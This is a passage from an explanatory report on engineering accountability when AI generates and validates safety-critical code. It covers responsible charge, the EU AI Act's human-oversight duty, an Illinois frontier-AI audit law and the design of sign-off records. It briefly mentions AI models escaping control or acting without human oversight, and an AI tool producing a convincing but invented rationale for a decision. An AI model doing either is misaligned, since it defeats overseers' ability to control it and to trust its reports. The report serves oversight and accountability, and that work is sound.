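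This doesn't conflict with the rules on independence, because a project needs both an engineer in charge and a separate checker. The supplier can't have one person sign for both roles.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the concept of responsible charge to an engineer's use of AI in Case 24-02. The engineer had used AI-assisted software to draft design documents and had reviewed them only cursorily. The documents contained wrong dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it didn't consider using the software unethical in itself. The opinion guides engineers but doesn't bind the courts.

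Responsible charge probably wouldn't apply to the lane-keeping engineer. Most states let engineers work on their employer's own products without a licence, and NCEES stopped offering its professional exam in software engineering in 2019. The duty matters more in fields such as structural engineering, where the law often requires a licensed engineer's seal.

The joint code of ethics of two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, applies more widely. Under the code, software engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and has passed appropriate tests. The lane-keeping engineer couldn't have formed that belief from a clean AI summary without knowing how often the validator misses faults. But unlike losing a licence, breaking the code doesn't by itself bar an engineer from practising.

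### Europe's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions for a meaningful human review, although neither article sets a minimum review time.

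The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it and changed which products it covers.

| Where the AI is used | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk use on the Act's own list, such as a safety component in running an electricity supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, that need outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
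| Machinery | No, but the Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | No, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for them | No single date |
| An AI validator used only during development | Probably not | None |

The lane-keeping function is therefore outside the direct duty even if it uses AI to recognise lane markings. The validator is probably outside it too. For products, the Act deals with AI used as a safety component, and a tool that stays on the supplier's computers isn't part of the car.

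The European Union's 2026 changes exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, but include any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A lawyer could argue that the second rule covers a validator whose missed fault kills someone, but this reading seems strained because the definition of a safety component still refers to part of a product or of an AI system.

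The Act also requires a company that supplies tools used in a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This rule could cover some development tools, so the maker of an AI-based medical device might use it to get information about a validator's known weaknesses from its vendor. The lane-keeping supplier could not rely on the Act and would have to negotiate for the same information.

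### Illinois and the auditor's signature

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first American state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to have an annual independent audit. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their developers need the audit if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

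Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

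The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry them out. It must also list the people who took part and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the law gives injured people no new right to sue.

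These rules are stronger than the voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic in that the developer can't skip the audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also tests compliance with the law's requirements, which centre on a safety framework the company writes itself, so a careful auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework. The law gives the auditor no power to stop a release.

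The Illinois law protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. An employee in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's contacts with METR might therefore have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

The law also would not help after the lane-keeping crash, even if one of these developers had built the generator, because it does not cover a model writing a bad torque limit. It concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

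### A record that shows what the signer knew

After the crash, investigators would need to know what each person had seen and decided. Ji proposes that a named person make every assertion in an engineering model, at a stated point in the project. AI contributions would carry a label and remain proposals until someone reviewed and accepted them. The model would also show whether a number was an estimate, a target or a verified result.

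For the sample car with the impossible 10-metre stopping distance, the record might show that the figure came from a regulation's dry-road test, that it was only a target, and that the brake team still had to account for poor roads. Ji points out that engineers often have such information but leave it in meeting minutes and other documents that are never given to an AI tool. They then reconstruct their reasons when certification approaches. Recording the reasons at the time is better, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember it differently.

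Recording who signed off on an assertion is useful only if that person had a real chance to judge it. If one engineer signed off on hundreds of AI-written changes a month, investigators would mainly learn whom to blame. Ji argues that the usual structure of accountability remains in place because qualified people still verify the outputs, but they need enough time to do so. Ji also calls for trials of the approach, and no published study appears to have tested whether it catches more faults.

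Ji identifies a more specific weakness in SysML, a language for describing engineered systems. SysML can record that a component satisfies a requirement, but the link has no place to say how or under what conditions. A record linking the steering code to the torque limit would look complete. If it also had to list the torques tested, a reader might notice that none was negative.

A useful sign-off record for the torque function might look like this:

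| Item | Entry of little use | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool versions | AI review complete | Exact versions, instructions and settings of the generator and validator, with the validator's last measured miss rate |
| Evidence seen | All tests passed | Read the torque function and its 14 test inputs, all positive; did not read the code that receives sensor messages |
| Disagreements | None recorded | Tester asked for a bench test in both directions; project manager refused because no motor was available |
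| Reasons for acceptance | No open findings | Accepted for the test track only, because nobody has tested leftward torque |
| Reviewer | A name | Name, relevant experience, time spent and who can overrule a refusal |

Filling in the useful version could have exposed the fault before release. It would also protect an engineer who had objected and show investigators that the project manager had refused the bench test. Software can record the tool versions automatically, as Idaho National Laboratory partly does by keeping agents' session logs. The reviewer should write the reasons, because an AI tool could produce a convincing explanation for a decision that nobody had thought about.

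Companies may hesitate to keep such candid records because a court could order their disclosure. Under the European Union's directive, a company can be made to disclose only evidence it has, so one that never records disagreements has fewer embarrassing documents to hand over. But a court may presume a defect when a technically complex claim is excessively hard to prove and a defect is likely, and a manufacturer without records would struggle to rebut that presumption. Regulators and customers could also make a proper record a condition of accepting the product, so that companies wouldn't benefit from leaving out disagreements.

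The records have to last as long as claims can be brought. Under the directive, that is generally ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. An AI vendor may have withdrawn the validator by then, so the supplier should keep the validator's full output rather than rely on rerunning the review.

The supplier also needs a record of the decision to let the validator replace a human reader, because the files on the torque function would not contain it. The record should include the manager who approved the change, the evidence for the validator's miss rate, the checks that were supposed to remain, and who can bring the human reader back.
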